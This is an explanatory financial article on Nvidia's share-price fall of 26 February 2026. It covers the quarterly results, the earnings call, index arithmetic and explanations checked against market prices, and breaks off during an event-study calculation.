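# Nvidia's share-price fall of 26 February 2026 and the fear of AI in financial markets

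## Nvidia's business and how share prices respond to results

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the chips AI developers use to train and run their models. In February 2026 it was the most valuable public company in the world. On 25 February it reported quarterly revenue 73% higher than a year before, and the next day its shares fell 5.49%. Press reports attributed the fall to doubts about whether Nvidia's customers could keep up their spending on AI data centers. The same month, investors sold shares in software firms, insurance brokers, wealth managers and several other kinds of business, apparently for the opposite reason. They feared that AI would work well enough to take those companies' customers away.

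### What Nvidia sells and who buys it

Nvidia's core product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia introduced it in 1999 for video games. In 2006 the company released CUDA, software that lets programmers use GPUs for other work. Neural networks turned out to suit GPUs very well, because running one mostly means doing huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. In its annual report, Nvidia (2026) dates the "Big Bang" of AI to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet, running on Nvidia GPUs, won an image-recognition contest.

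A modern AI model is far too big for one chip, so Nvidia also sells the networking that joins chips together, a business it expanded by buying Mellanox in 2020. Its Blackwell design, launched in 2024, connects 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in one liquid-cooled system, and customers can link hundreds of thousands of GPUs to work as a single computer. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* lists $51.3 billion of data center revenue from computing in the three months to 25 January 2026 and $11.0 billion from networking, more than triple the networking figure a year earlier.

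Nvidia relies on other companies to make its products. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce the chips, other suppliers provide memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai assemble the finished systems. This arrangement is very profitable. In that quarter Nvidia kept 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products. However, the company must order parts and factory time well before it knows what customers will want, and lead times for some products have exceeded a year.

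The biggest buyers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the large cloud companies known as hyperscalers. Nvidia does not publish its sales to each of them, but it does publish a total for a slightly wider group, the public clouds plus the world's largest consumer internet companies. According to a breakdown it issued a quarter later, this group accounted for $33.8 billion of the $62.3 billion of data center revenue, or 54%. The other $28.5 billion came from smaller cloud firms that specialize in AI, industrial companies and other enterprises. Sales to this second group grew faster, rising 37% from the previous quarter, compared with 11% for the first group.

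It is hard to tell from those totals who ultimately pays for Nvidia's products. Nvidia reports that two direct customers, which it does not name, accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in fiscal 2026. A direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for another company, so these percentages may not match any one cloud company's spending. Many AI developers also rent computing time from cloud companies instead of owning the machines. GPU orders therefore depend on cloud companies' budgets, which depend partly on how much rent AI developers and other tenants can afford.

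Three years earlier, Nvidia still earned a third of its revenue from gaming. The table, based on Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* and the fiscal 2026 figures, shows how quickly its mix of revenue changed. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is roughly calendar 2025.

| Period | Total revenue | Data center revenue | Data center share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $27.0 billion | $15.0 billion | 56% |
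| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $47.5 billion | 78% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $115.2 billion | 88% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $193.7 billion | 90% |
| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 | $68.1 billion | $62.3 billion | 91% |

Nvidia's annual gaming revenue grew from $9.1 billion to $16.0 billion, while its data center revenue rose almost thirteenfold. The company's prospects now depend almost entirely on how many AI data centers other companies choose to build.

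### The terms of a results day

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Nvidia had 24.3 billion shares in February 2026, so each $1 change in the share price changed its market value by $24.3 billion. At a company this size, a record loss in dollars can be a modest percentage fall, even when it exceeds the entire value of most other companies.

The larger a company is, the more a fall in its share price also affects other people's savings. The S&P 500, the best-known American share index, weights each company roughly in proportion to its market value. If a company has a weight of 8%, a 5% fall in its shares lowers the index by 0.4% even if no other share price changes, and anyone with a pension in a fund that tracks the index bears part of the loss.

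The earnings multiple is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. Nvidia earned $4.90 a share in fiscal 2026, so the multiple would be 20 at a share price of $98 and 40 at $196. Investors often use the coming year's forecast profit instead, which gives a lower multiple for a growing company. Two multiples are therefore comparable only if they use profit for the same year.

Two forecasts are important when a company reports quarterly results. The consensus estimate is the average of the forecasts published by analysts at banks and brokers, and it varies a little depending on which firm collects them. Guidance is the company's own forecast for the next quarter. When reporters write that a company "beat expectations", they normally mean the consensus. The investors who set the share price may have hoped for more, particularly if the company has often beaten the consensus before.

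In May 2023, Nvidia's share price responded more to the company's forecast than to the quarter just finished. Nvidia (2023) reported revenue of $7.19 billion, which was above its own guidance of $6.5 billion but 13% lower than a year earlier. It also forecast $11 billion for the next quarter, some 53% more than analysts had expected, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s $184 Billion Jump in Five Charts* (2023), and the shares rose 24% in a day. The reverse happened in February 2026, when sales had risen and the shares fell.

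### Why a share can fall after good results

In principle, a share is worth all the profits its owner can expect from it for as long as the company lasts, with later profits reduced by a discount rate. At a rate of 10%, a profit of $110 a year from now is worth $100 today, because $100 invested at 10% would grow to $110 by then. For a profit two years away, investors divide by 1.1 twice.

Take an imaginary company that will earn 100 in its first year, 150 in its second, 225 in its third and 225 in every year after that. (The example treats profit as cash that goes straight to the owners, which real accounts do not quite allow.) Today's value of the first three years is

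100/1.1 + 150/1.1² + 225/1.1³ = 90.9 + 124.0 + 169.0 = 383.9.

At a discount rate of 10%, a constant 225 a year for ever is worth 225/0.10 = 2,250 at the end of year three. Dividing by 1.1³ gives its value today, 1,690.5. Adding the present value of the first three years makes the company worth about 2,074, more than four fifths of which comes from the years after the third annual report.

Now suppose profits halve after year three, to 112.5 a year. The first three years still contribute 383.9, but later profits contribute only 845.2, so the total falls by 41%, to about 1,229. Yet the two companies would report the same profits for the first twelve quarters.

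Investors usually adjust the odds they give each path rather than switch completely from one to the other. If they were certain of the first path and now give the second a 13.5% chance, the value falls by roughly 5.5%, from 2,074 to about 1,960 (0.865 × 2,074 + 0.135 × 1,229).

Good news about the current year has little effect by comparison. If the first year's profit is 110 instead of 100 and profits in later years don't change, the value rises by 9.1, or 0.4%. An increase of just over one percentage point in the chance of the bad path would cancel that gain. A strong quarter moves a share price a lot only when it persuades investors to raise their forecasts for later years, as Nvidia's guidance did in May 2023.

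The example is an illustration, not an estimate of what investors believed about Nvidia in February 2026. It uses 13.5% because that figure produces a fall of about the right size, but other changes would do as well. If the first path stays certain and investors raise the discount rate from 10% to 10.5%, as they might if interest rates rose or the business began to look riskier, the value falls by 5.1% with no change in expected profits. Shareholders also sell for reasons that have little to do with forecasts, such as wanting to hold less of one company after its price has risen a great deal. Given this arithmetic, a fall after good results is unsurprising, but nobody can tell from its size alone which belief changed.

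### The boom up to January 2026, and two falls in 2025

Nvidia was in a slump at the start of 2023. Nvidia (2023) reported flat revenue for fiscal 2023, a 27% drop in gaming sales and a 55% drop in earnings per share. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before that fiscal year ended, and technology companies racing to build similar chatbots needed GPUs. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026 was eleven times its revenue in the same quarter three years earlier. Its yearly net profit rose from $4.4 billion to $120.1 billion over those three years.

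The share price also rose enormously, though from May 2023 onward it rose less than the business did. Nvidia's market value more than quadrupled, from $939 billion after that month's jump to a little over $4 trillion in late July 2025, while its quarterly revenue grew six and a half times. Buyers in May 2023 had paid for expected growth, and the company then grew more than they had paid for. By 2026 it had become "a proxy for the entire AI boom", as the *Fortune* reporter Goldman (2026) wrote in *With markets jittery after weeks of tech selloffs*. She also listed the threats investors were watching: Meta had just agreed to buy chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, and Amazon and Google were putting their own chips into data centers.

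That confidence fell sharply twice in 2025. On Monday 27 January, investors were alarmed by a cheap and capable AI model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Nvidia's shares were down more than 15% by midday in New York, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), and closed down nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*), which Nusca (2025) called the largest single-day loss for any company in American history. Broadcom, Arm and Oracle, which also had much to gain from AI spending, each lost more than 10%.

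The worry was that if developers could train good models on far less hardware, they would order fewer GPUs. For the imaginary company above, a 17% fall would require about a 42% chance of the bad path, which suggests how sharply investors changed their minds. A reasonable counterargument was that cheaper AI would find more uses and so need more chips in total, and the next year's sales supported it. Revenue from the big cloud and internet companies fell from $19.1 billion to $17.6 billion in the following quarter, but revenue from other buyers rose by more, and a year after the scare the big companies were spending $33.8 billion a quarter. Four quarters of sales cannot settle a question about the next decade, but the collapse in orders that some people who sold shares seem to have feared had not come by January 2026.

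Nvidia's shares fell in April 2025 because of both tariffs and export controls, though the falls are usually attributed to tariffs alone. President Trump's announcement of wide-ranging import tariffs on 2 April pulled down shares across the market, including those of Nvidia, whose suppliers are mostly in Asia. On 15 April Nvidia disclosed that the American government would require a license for exports to China of the H20, an AI chip it sold there, and that it would take a $5.5 billion charge as a result. Fortune (2025) reported that the shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, while Nellis and Freifeld of Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported a fall of 6%. The shares opened about 6% down the next morning. Quartz noted that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, was also warning about tariffs that day.

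The charge came to $4.5 billion, somewhat less than Nvidia had feared, but the company did lose business. The US government granted some H20 licenses in August 2025, which brought in only about $60 million of revenue. Investors sold the shares in April because the government had just blocked some of Nvidia's sales, a much more definite reason than the guess about future demand that drove the selling in January. The bad news in both months came from outside Nvidia's quarterly results.

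## Nvidia's results and the share fall of 26 February 2026

Nvidia published its fourth-quarter results on Wednesday 25 February, after the New York stock market had closed. Its revenue, profit and outlook for the next quarter all beat analysts' forecasts. The company's market value had fallen by about $259 billion by the close on Thursday.

### The quarter and the forecast

Nvidia (2026) reported record revenue of $68.1 billion, 73% more than a year earlier and 20% more than in the previous quarter. Data center revenue grew slightly faster, by 75% on the year and 22% on the quarter, to $62.3 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia tops Wall Street's expectations again as data center revenue surges 75%* (2026), analysts had expected $66.2 billion in total and $60.7 billion from data centers, so Nvidia beat both forecasts by just under 3%.

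Networking revenue rose 263% from a year earlier, while computing revenue rose 58%. Part of the difference comes from a change in what Nvidia sells. Its Blackwell racks include the networking switches that connect their 72 GPUs, and by this quarter those systems brought in about two thirds of data center revenue.

Nvidia's smaller businesses had a mixed quarter. Gaming revenue fell 13% from the previous three months, and Nvidia warned that tight supplies would hold it back further. Automotive revenue was $604 million, below a forecast of $655 million. Neither had much effect on total revenue, 91% of which came from data centers.

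Investors were also watching the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products. It had dropped in the first half of the year, when Nvidia was moving customers to the more complicated Blackwell systems and writing off the H20 chips it could no longer sell to China. Gerut (2026), in *What AI bubble?*, wrote that investors were ready to react sharply to any hint of a further fall. The margin instead rose to 75.0% from 73.4% in the previous quarter, slightly above Nvidia's forecast of 74.8%. Nvidia expected about the same margin for the next quarter.

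Nvidia's guidance differed more from analysts' forecasts than anything in its results did. The company expected revenue of $78.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, in the quarter to April. The consensus was $72.6 billion, according to *Nvidia shares fall as upbeat forecasts fail to excite investors* (Singh, Ajmera and Masoni, 2026). Even the bottom of Nvidia's range, $76.4 billion, was nearly $4 billion higher. The $5.4 billion surprise was larger in dollars than the one of about $3.8 billion that sent the shares up 24% in May 2023, but far smaller as a percentage of the consensus (7% against 53%).

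Nvidia's $78 billion forecast included no data center computing revenue from China, so any such sales would add to it. In February the American government had allowed Nvidia to ship small amounts of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to particular Chinese customers. Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue under that license and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Each chip would also have to pass through the United States for inspection, which would incur a 25% tariff. SiliconANGLE's report that Nvidia had left out all possible revenue from China slightly overstates the exclusion, because the forecast could still include other sales there, such as gaming chips.

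### Two figures for profit per share

Nvidia published two figures for its profit per share, $1.76 and $1.62. The higher one follows standard American accounting rules (GAAP), which require a company to count certain changes in the value of shares it owns as profit or loss, even if it has not sold them. Nvidia's stakes in the chipmaker Intel and other companies gained $5.5 billion during the quarter.

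The lower figure is adjusted to leave out items that Nvidia considers separate from its ongoing business. The table shows how Nvidia got from one figure to the other. Each per-share amount is the item divided by 24.4 billion shares, including shares Nvidia expects to issue to employees.

| | Billions of dollars | Cents per share |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit under GAAP | 42.96 | 175.8 |
| Take out gains on shareholdings | −5.49 | −22.5 |
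| Add back employees' pay in Nvidia shares | +1.63 | +6.7 |
| Add back acquisition and other costs | +0.19 | +0.8 |
| Adjust the tax | +0.26 | +1.1 |
| Adjusted net profit | 39.55 | 161.9 |

Analysts forecast the adjusted figure because a rise in Intel's share price has nothing to do with how many GPUs Nvidia sold. The consensus was $1.53, so Nvidia beat it by 9 cents, or 6%. FXStreet's *Nvidia beats Q4 consensus, hikes guidance, stock up 3% afterhours* (2026) gives a gap of 8 cents, presumably because it used a different set of forecasts. SiliconANGLE compared the $1.53 with the unadjusted $1.76, which gives a gap of 23 cents, or 15%. More than half of that gap comes from comparing an adjusted forecast with an unadjusted result. The mistake is easy to make because the two figures had matched to the cent in the previous quarter ($1.30) and a year earlier ($0.89), when the adjustments happened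 to cancel out.

The same choice affects the apparent growth in net profit, which was 94% on the year under GAAP and 79% on the adjusted measure. The adjusted figure is the better guide to the chip business, although it too makes the company look better, because it excludes the cost of share-based pay. Nvidia said it would include that cost from the next quarter. It forecast adjusted operating expenses of $7.5 billion, up from $5.1 billion in the quarter just finished, but $1.9 billion of the new figure is share-based pay that the old one left out.

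### The evening of 25 February

Nvidia's shares had closed that afternoon at $195.63, their highest close in three months. Fortune (2026) reported that they had risen 1.4% in anticipation of the results and helped to lift the S&P 500 by 0.8%. Expectations were high but not extreme. When Benzinga (2026) asked viewers of its online stock-market show what would happen next, 53% chose a good result that the share price already reflected, and 30% chose a huge one that would take the shares to new highs. The poll is weak evidence about investors in general, but the majority's prediction looked right that night.

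Trading continues electronically after the main market closes at 4 p.m., but with far fewer buyers and sellers, so small orders can move prices a long way. Nvidia's shares rose at first after the results, by more than 3% according to FXStreet and by 2.9%, to $201.36, according to Benzinga. Before 6 p.m., Gerut reported that they had lost much of that gain.

In her prepared remarks on Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), which began at 5 p.m., the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said she expected revenue to grow in every quarter of calendar 2026. Nvidia had previously told investors that it could see $500 billion of revenue from Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, over 2025 and 2026, and she now expected to exceed what that figure had implied. She added that Nvidia had secured parts and factory time for shipments into 2027. These commitments had almost doubled in three months to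 $95.2 billion.

In the first question, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how confident Nvidia was that its customers could keep increasing their budgets, and whether Nvidia could still grow if they did not. The biggest cloud companies were on course to spend close to $700 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in 2026. Many investors doubted that they could spend even more in 2027, because the spending was already reducing their cash flow.

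Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, said he was confident that its customers' cash flow would grow, because "compute is revenues". AI services produce tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Users pay for tokens, directly or through a subscription, and producing them takes computing power. A cloud company can therefore produce and sell more tokens if it installs more GPUs, and it stops growing if it stops buying them. Huang thought that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software, had recently made this true on a large scale, since an agent may run for hours and use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

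He had some evidence that computing power was scarce enough for an extra GPU to bring extra revenue. Later in the call he said that customers were fully using even six-year-old Nvidia GPUs and that the price of renting them was rising, as one would expect in a shortage. He also thought that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had increased its revenue about tenfold in a year and could have sold more with more capacity.

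Arya had asked about cash, however, which is different from revenue. If a cloud company spends $100 billion on a data center that brings in $30 billion a year after running costs, its revenue rises, but it is still $70 billion short after the first year. It recovers its money only if customers keep paying similar prices for more than three years. If it builds a bigger data center every year, the shortfall can keep growing even if each project eventually pays off. Huang's argument accounts for the first year's sales but depends on an assumption that the later sales will follow.

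Huang did not directly answer the second half of Arya's question, whether Nvidia could grow if its customers' spending stayed flat. He came closest when Atif Malik of Citigroup asked about Nvidia's software. A data center can draw only a limited amount of electricity, Huang said, so the chips that produce the most tokens per watt bring their owner the most revenue. If Nvidia's chips are the best on that measure, a customer with a fixed budget has a reason to spend more of it on them. But Nvidia already has most of the market, so it can grow only to a limited extent by taking a larger share of fixed budgets.

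The last question on the call was about Huang's earlier forecast that the world would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on data centers by 2030. He replied that companies used to invest $300 billion to $400 billion a year in conventional computing, and that AI needs a thousand times as much computation. Spending need not rise nearly as much, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Kress had said earlier that Blackwell systems could produce tokens at as little as a thirty-fifth of the cost of Nvidia's previous design, and that Rubin could cut the cost by up to another 90%. Customers' bills will rise only if their use of AI grows faster than its cost falls, and Huang gave no figures on that.

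Timothy Arcuri of UBS said that despite the good results, "the stock hasn't really gone up much", and asked why Nvidia did not use its cash to buy back a large number of its shares. Nvidia had generated $34.9 billion of free cash flow in the quarter and returned $4.1 billion of it, or 12%, to shareholders, compared with 43% over the full year. Kress answered that buybacks and dividends would continue, but that supporting suppliers and the young companies building on Nvidia's technology was among the most important uses of the money.

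### The fall on 26 February

The rest of the after-hours gain disappeared overnight, and the shares began to fall soon after the market opened on Thursday. Singh and colleagues reported them down 4.8% at $186.28 in morning trading. By 1 p.m. they had recovered slightly to $187.26, down 4.3%, according to Briefing.com's *NVIDIA's losses weigh on the market* (2026). Briefing.com's *NVIDIA pullback weighs on market* (2026) recorded that they fell again in the afternoon and closed at $184.89, down $10.74 or 5.49%. Someone who had bought at $201.36 the evening before because of the results had lost 8% by Thursday's close.

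Most of the fall came within hours of the opening, well after the results and the call had become public. Investors had had all night to read the accounts, so they probably did not change their minds because of a detail they found only after trading began.

Nvidia lost $259 billion in market value, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures reported in Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia's Market Cap Posts Biggest Drop Since March 2025*. It was the seventh-largest one-day loss on record for an American company. Four of the six larger losses were also Nvidia's, as Osipov noted, and Microsoft and Apple had one each.

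That ranking is due in large part to Nvidia's size. In May 2023, when the company was worth $939 billion, a fall of 5.49% would have cost shareholders about $52 billion. The loss in February 2026 was bigger than the $184 billion Nvidia gained in a single day in May 2023, but less than half of what it lost on the day of the DeepSeek scare in January 2025.

Nvidia's size also explains why reports gave two different dates for its last comparable loss. In dollars, the loss was Nvidia's largest since 3 March 2025. In percentage terms, it was the largest since April 2025, the month of the tariff announcement and the H20 restrictions. The shares were much cheaper that April, so a larger percentage fall wiped out less money. At a price of $100, they would have had to drop almost 11% in a day to lose $259 billion. The percentage is the better measure of how sharply investors changed their minds.

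### How one company pulled down the index

The S&P 500 fell 37.27 points on Thursday, or 0.5%, to 6,908.86, according to the Associated Press (2026). Shortly before the close, WSB-TV carried an Associated Press report that seven stocks in the index were rising for every three falling, and that Nvidia alone accounted for more than three quarters of the index's loss.

Those figures are enough to work out how much Nvidia counts in the index. The S&P 500 had closed on Wednesday at 6,946.13, so Thursday's loss was 0.537%. Three quarters of that is 0.402%, and dividing it by the fall in Nvidia's shares gives

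weight = 0.402% / 5.49% = 7.3%.

Since Nvidia's part was "more than" three quarters, its weight was a little higher than this, say 7.4%. Other figures agree fairly well. At Wednesday's close Nvidia was worth $4.75 trillion, or 7.6% of the $62.5 trillion that *S&P 500 Components, 1960-2025* (2026) gives for the whole index that month. This slightly overstates Nvidia's weight, because the S&P 500 leaves out shares held by founders and other insiders. In early May, with the shares at $215.20, US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026) listed Nvidia at 7.78%.

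Nvidia made up 7.4% of the index, so a saver with $10,000 in a fund that tracks it lost about $41 that day from Nvidia's fall and about $13 from the other companies combined.

The "three quarters" figure, however, depends as much on the other companies as on Nvidia. At 1 p.m. the S&P 500 was down 76 points, twice as much as at the close. Given Nvidia's 7.4% weight in the index, the loss at each time divides between Nvidia and the other companies roughly as follows.

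| | 1 p.m. | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Nvidia's shares | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Index points lost through Nvidia | 22 | 28 |
| Index points lost through all other companies, after gains | 54 | 9 |
| Total fall in the index | 76 | 37 |

At lunchtime Nvidia accounted for less than a third of the index's fall. That proportion then more than doubled, mainly because the rest of the market recovered. If the other companies had gained another 9 points, Nvidia would have accounted for 100% of the fall. If they had gained another 40, the index would have risen and the percentage would have been meaningless. Nvidia's contribution in points is a steadier measure because it does not depend on how other companies' shares move.

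On the same day, a version of the S&P 500 that gives every company the same weight rose 0.6%. Nvidia makes up about 0.2% of that version, so its fall lowered the index by only a hundredth of a percent. The Russell 2000, which covers smaller companies, gained 0.5%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which weights its 30 members by share price instead of market value, ended 17 points higher, practically unchanged. The Nasdaq Composite, which large technology companies dominate, lost 1.2%.

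Other large technology companies also fell. Broadcom and AMD, which also sell AI chips, each lost more than 3%, while Alphabet lost 1.9% and Amazon 1.3%. Banks rose, and so did software companies, whose shares had been falling for weeks. The S&P 500 was down less than one point from the previous Friday.

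## Why the shares fell: the explanations checked against prices

Journalists and analysts offered several explanations for Nvidia's fall. They could not observe why each shareholder sold, but most of the explanations imply something about how other prices should have moved that day. For example, if investors were leaving Nvidia for its rivals, the rivals' shares should have risen. Some of the explanations fit the closing prices poorly, and two fit them about equally well.

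### How big a move traders expected

Shares often move a lot after results, so a fall of 5.49% needs less explaining than it would on an ordinary day. Option prices give a rough idea of how large a move traders expected. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell at one. Someone who buys both, with the fixed price equal to the current share price, makes money if the shares rise or fall by more than the pair cost. With the shares at $195.63 and a pair costing $10.96, the buyer breaks even on a move of 5.6%.

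Traders call this break-even point the implied move. ORATS's *Is NVDA earnings volatility underpriced?* describes it as a reflection of what traders will pay for movement, not a forecast. Before the results, ORATS put Nvidia's implied move at about 5.6%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Options traders price Nvidia’s smallest post‑earnings swing in three years* (2026). The average over the previous 12 quarters was 7.6%. Nvidia's shares then fell by $10.74, so the buyer in the example would have lost 22 cents. The fall was almost exactly the size traders had priced in, but the implied move doesn't show whether a share will rise or fall.

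The fall also looks fairly normal compared with how the shares moved after earlier results. The table shows the moves after eight earnings reports, using figures from Trefis' *How Will NVIDIA Stock React To Its Upcoming Earnings?* (2026).

| Results published | Next day | After five trading days |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | +9.3% | +16.4% |
| August 2024 | −6.4% | −14.6% |
| November 2024 | +0.5% | −7.2% |
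| February 2025 | −8.5% | −10.6% |
| May 2025 | +3.2% | +5.3% |
| August 2025 | −0.8% | −5.5% |
| November 2025 | −3.2% | −3.4% |
| February 2026 | −5.5% | −6.4% |

Nvidia's shares moved by an average of 7.4%, up or down, on the day after each of the 12 earnings reports before February 2026. Three jumps of 14% or more in 2023 and early 2024 account for most of that average, and the other nine moves averaged 3.8%. The February 2026 fall was fairly large compared with those nine, though smaller than the fall a year earlier. The shares can also move this much without new results. They rose 7.9% on 6 February, according to Stock Alarm's *Historical prices*.

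### The explanations and what they predict

Most reports blamed doubts about customers' spending. The Associated Press, in a closing report carried by WTOP, described a growing worry that customers would eventually buy fewer chips because they might never earn back what they had spent on AI. Singh and colleagues quoted J.P. Morgan analysts, who linked the fall to uncertainty about Nvidia's data center growth in 2027, after customers had increased their budgets so much. But the bank said concerns about 2027 were probably overblown and raised its share-price target from $250 to $265, according to *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia’s ‘Purchase Commitments’ Akin To Cisco* (Jain, 2026).

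If doubts about spending caused the fall, shares in other companies that sell chips for AI data centers should have fallen too, and shares in companies with little connection to AI should have moved much less. The prediction for the cloud companies is unclear. Their shares would fall if investors thought the new data centers would lose money, but lower spending would also leave the companies with more cash.

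Singh and colleagues also mentioned competition from rival chipmakers and from the custom chips that cloud companies design for themselves. This explanation predicts gains for AMD, which sells GPUs, and for Broadcom, which helps cloud companies develop custom chips. Alphabet and Amazon might also gain, since both have their own chips.

Another common view was that investors already expected good results, so the share price reflected them. The Associated Press wrote that Nvidia's successes had become so typical that "they're losing their oomph". The shares had closed at a three-month high the day before they fell. Chris Murphy of the trading firm Susquehanna had told Reuters before the results that with more than 80 analysts following Nvidia, there was less room for surprise. On the simplest version of this explanation, Nvidia's shares should have moved little and other companies' shares not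 at all.

Some of the selling may have come from funds closing a paired bet. A fund that expects AI to help chipmakers and hurt software firms can buy Nvidia and "short" software, which means borrowing software shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. By that week an exchange-traded fund of software shares had lost more than 27% since the start of the year, while Nvidia had gained about 3%, according to Kiplinger's *Nvidia Earnings* (2026). A fund with $100 on each side would have made roughly $30, nearly all of it from software. To collect the profit, it would have to sell Nvidia and buy back the software shares, which would push Nvidia's price down and software prices up.

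Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American housing before the 2008 financial crisis, published a warning on Thursday about Nvidia's supply commitments. A problem with Nvidia's own finances should hurt Nvidia much more than other chipmakers.

The last possible explanation is interest rates. Higher rates reduce what distant profits are worth today, so they tend to lower the share prices of most fast-growing companies, including software firms.

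The table compares these predictions with the closing prices in *NVIDIA pullback weighs on market*. The equal-weighted S&P 500 represents the average large company, and the software figure is for the same fund as before.

| Explanation | AMD and Broadcom | Alphabet and Amazon | Software | Average large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about spending | Fall | Unclear | Little change or a rise | Little change |
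| Competition | Rise | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| Results already expected | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Closing of paired bets | Fall, if the funds held them too | Little change | Rise | Little change |
| Burry's warning | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Higher interest rates | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| **Actual change** | **−3.4% and −3.2%** | **−1.9% and −1.3%** | **+2.2%** | **+0.6%** |

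### Explanations that fit poorly

Interest rates are the easiest explanation to rule out because they fell, which would normally raise share prices. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, a common benchmark for long-term rates, fell by 0.03 percentage points to 4.02%, its lowest close of the year. Cutting the discount rate by that much would raise the value of the imaginary company in the earlier valuation example by about 0.3%. The discount rate for a risky share also includes a risk premium, which bond yields do not show. That premium may have risen for Nvidia, but something other than interest rates must then have made the company look riskier.

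Competition explains the fall little better, because Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom fell too. They fell less than Nvidia but did no better than the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which covers the large chip companies listed in America and fell 3.2%. If competition had helped them while some other worry pulled the whole industry down, they should have fallen less than other chipmakers.

Investors had also known the main news about rivals for two days. On Tuesday 24 February AMD announced its chip deal with Meta, worth up to $60 billion, and AMD's shares were up more than 8% during the day's trading. Nvidia's shares gained 0.7% that day and another 1.4% on Wednesday.

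More news about a rival came on Thursday itself, when the technology site The Information reported that Meta had signed a multibillion-dollar deal to rent Google's AI chips and was discussing buying some for its own data centers (Arámburo, 2026, *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips, The Information reports*). The report probably came too late to affect Thursday's prices. Newsquawk filed its headline, *Meta (META) signed multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's (GOOG) AI chips*, under the Asian trading session, which begins in the evening in New York, and SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026) is marked 9:08 p.m.

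Alphabet's share price is also evidence against the deal as the cause of Nvidia's fall on 26 February. In November 2025, a report that Meta was negotiating for Google's chips added to a rally in Alphabet, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Google AI Chip Rivalry Escalates on Report of Meta Talks* (2025), but Alphabet fell on 26 February. The deal more plausibly influenced Nvidia's further 4.2% fall the next day.

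Burry's post came out early enough that it could have contributed to the fall. *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns a 'troubling' number in Nvidia's earnings* (Mohamed, 2026) described the post and was stamped 10:08 a.m., when Nvidia was down close to 3%, so Burry must have published it before the 9:30 opening or within about 40 minutes after it. Nvidia had opened at $194.27, only 0.7% below Wednesday's close, and never traded more than two cents above its opening price that day.

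Still, Burry used figures that Nvidia had published the evening before, and he had been betting publicly against the company since November. Most analysts saw the same supply commitments as a strength, according to Sherwood News' *Michael Burry flags “troubling” jump in Nvidia’s supply commitments*. His warning also gave investors little reason to sell other chipmakers, unless it reminded them of their doubts about demand. *NVIDIA's losses weigh on the market* reported Nvidia down 4.3% and the semiconductor index down 4.0% at 1 p.m., about three hours after Mohamed's article. If the post was scaring investors away from Nvidia in particular, the gap between the two should have been wider by then.

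High expectations can explain why the shares did not rise, but explaining a 5.5% fall requires a further assumption. Investors may have wanted more than the consensus. Nvidia's revenue guidance was 7% above the consensus reported by Singh and colleagues, but only 3% above the $75.9 billion consensus that Jain reported from another data provider. Another possibility is that some people bought shortly before the results, hoping for a quick jump, and sold when the jump faded. Thursday's fall erased six trading days of gains, and the shares closed almost exactly at their 17 February level.

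Nvidia's record gives this some support. E*TRADE's *Post-earnings patterns* describes falls after Nvidia's results as usual over the previous two years, and the shares were lower five trading days after six of the seven reports from August 2024 to February 2026. A fair coin would give six or more heads in seven tosses about one time in 16. Including the May 2024 report, after which the shares rose sharply, makes it six out of eight, and a fair coin would give at least that many heads about one time in seven. So the pattern may be partly luck. Even if investors do tend to sell Nvidia after its results, that would not explain why other chipmakers' shares fell.

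### An event study of the fall

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a share's movement comes from news about the company itself. They first work out how the share would probably have moved without the news, given what happened to the market or the industry that day. The difference between the actual and expected change is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M).

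Here R is the change in the share price and M is the change in the yardstick, usually a share index. The number b measures how strongly the share normally moves with the yardstick, and a is the share's average daily change when the yardstick does not move. Researchers estimate a and b from daily prices over several months before the event. The simplest version sets a to 0 and b to 1, which means subtracting M from R. For Nvidia on 26 February, that gives the following results.

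| Yardstick | Change in yardstick | Nvidia's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted S&P 500 | +0.6% | −6.1% |
| Ordinary S&P 500 | −0.5% | −5.0% |
| Ordinary S&P 500 without Nvidia | −0.1% | −5.3% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −3.2% | −2.3% |

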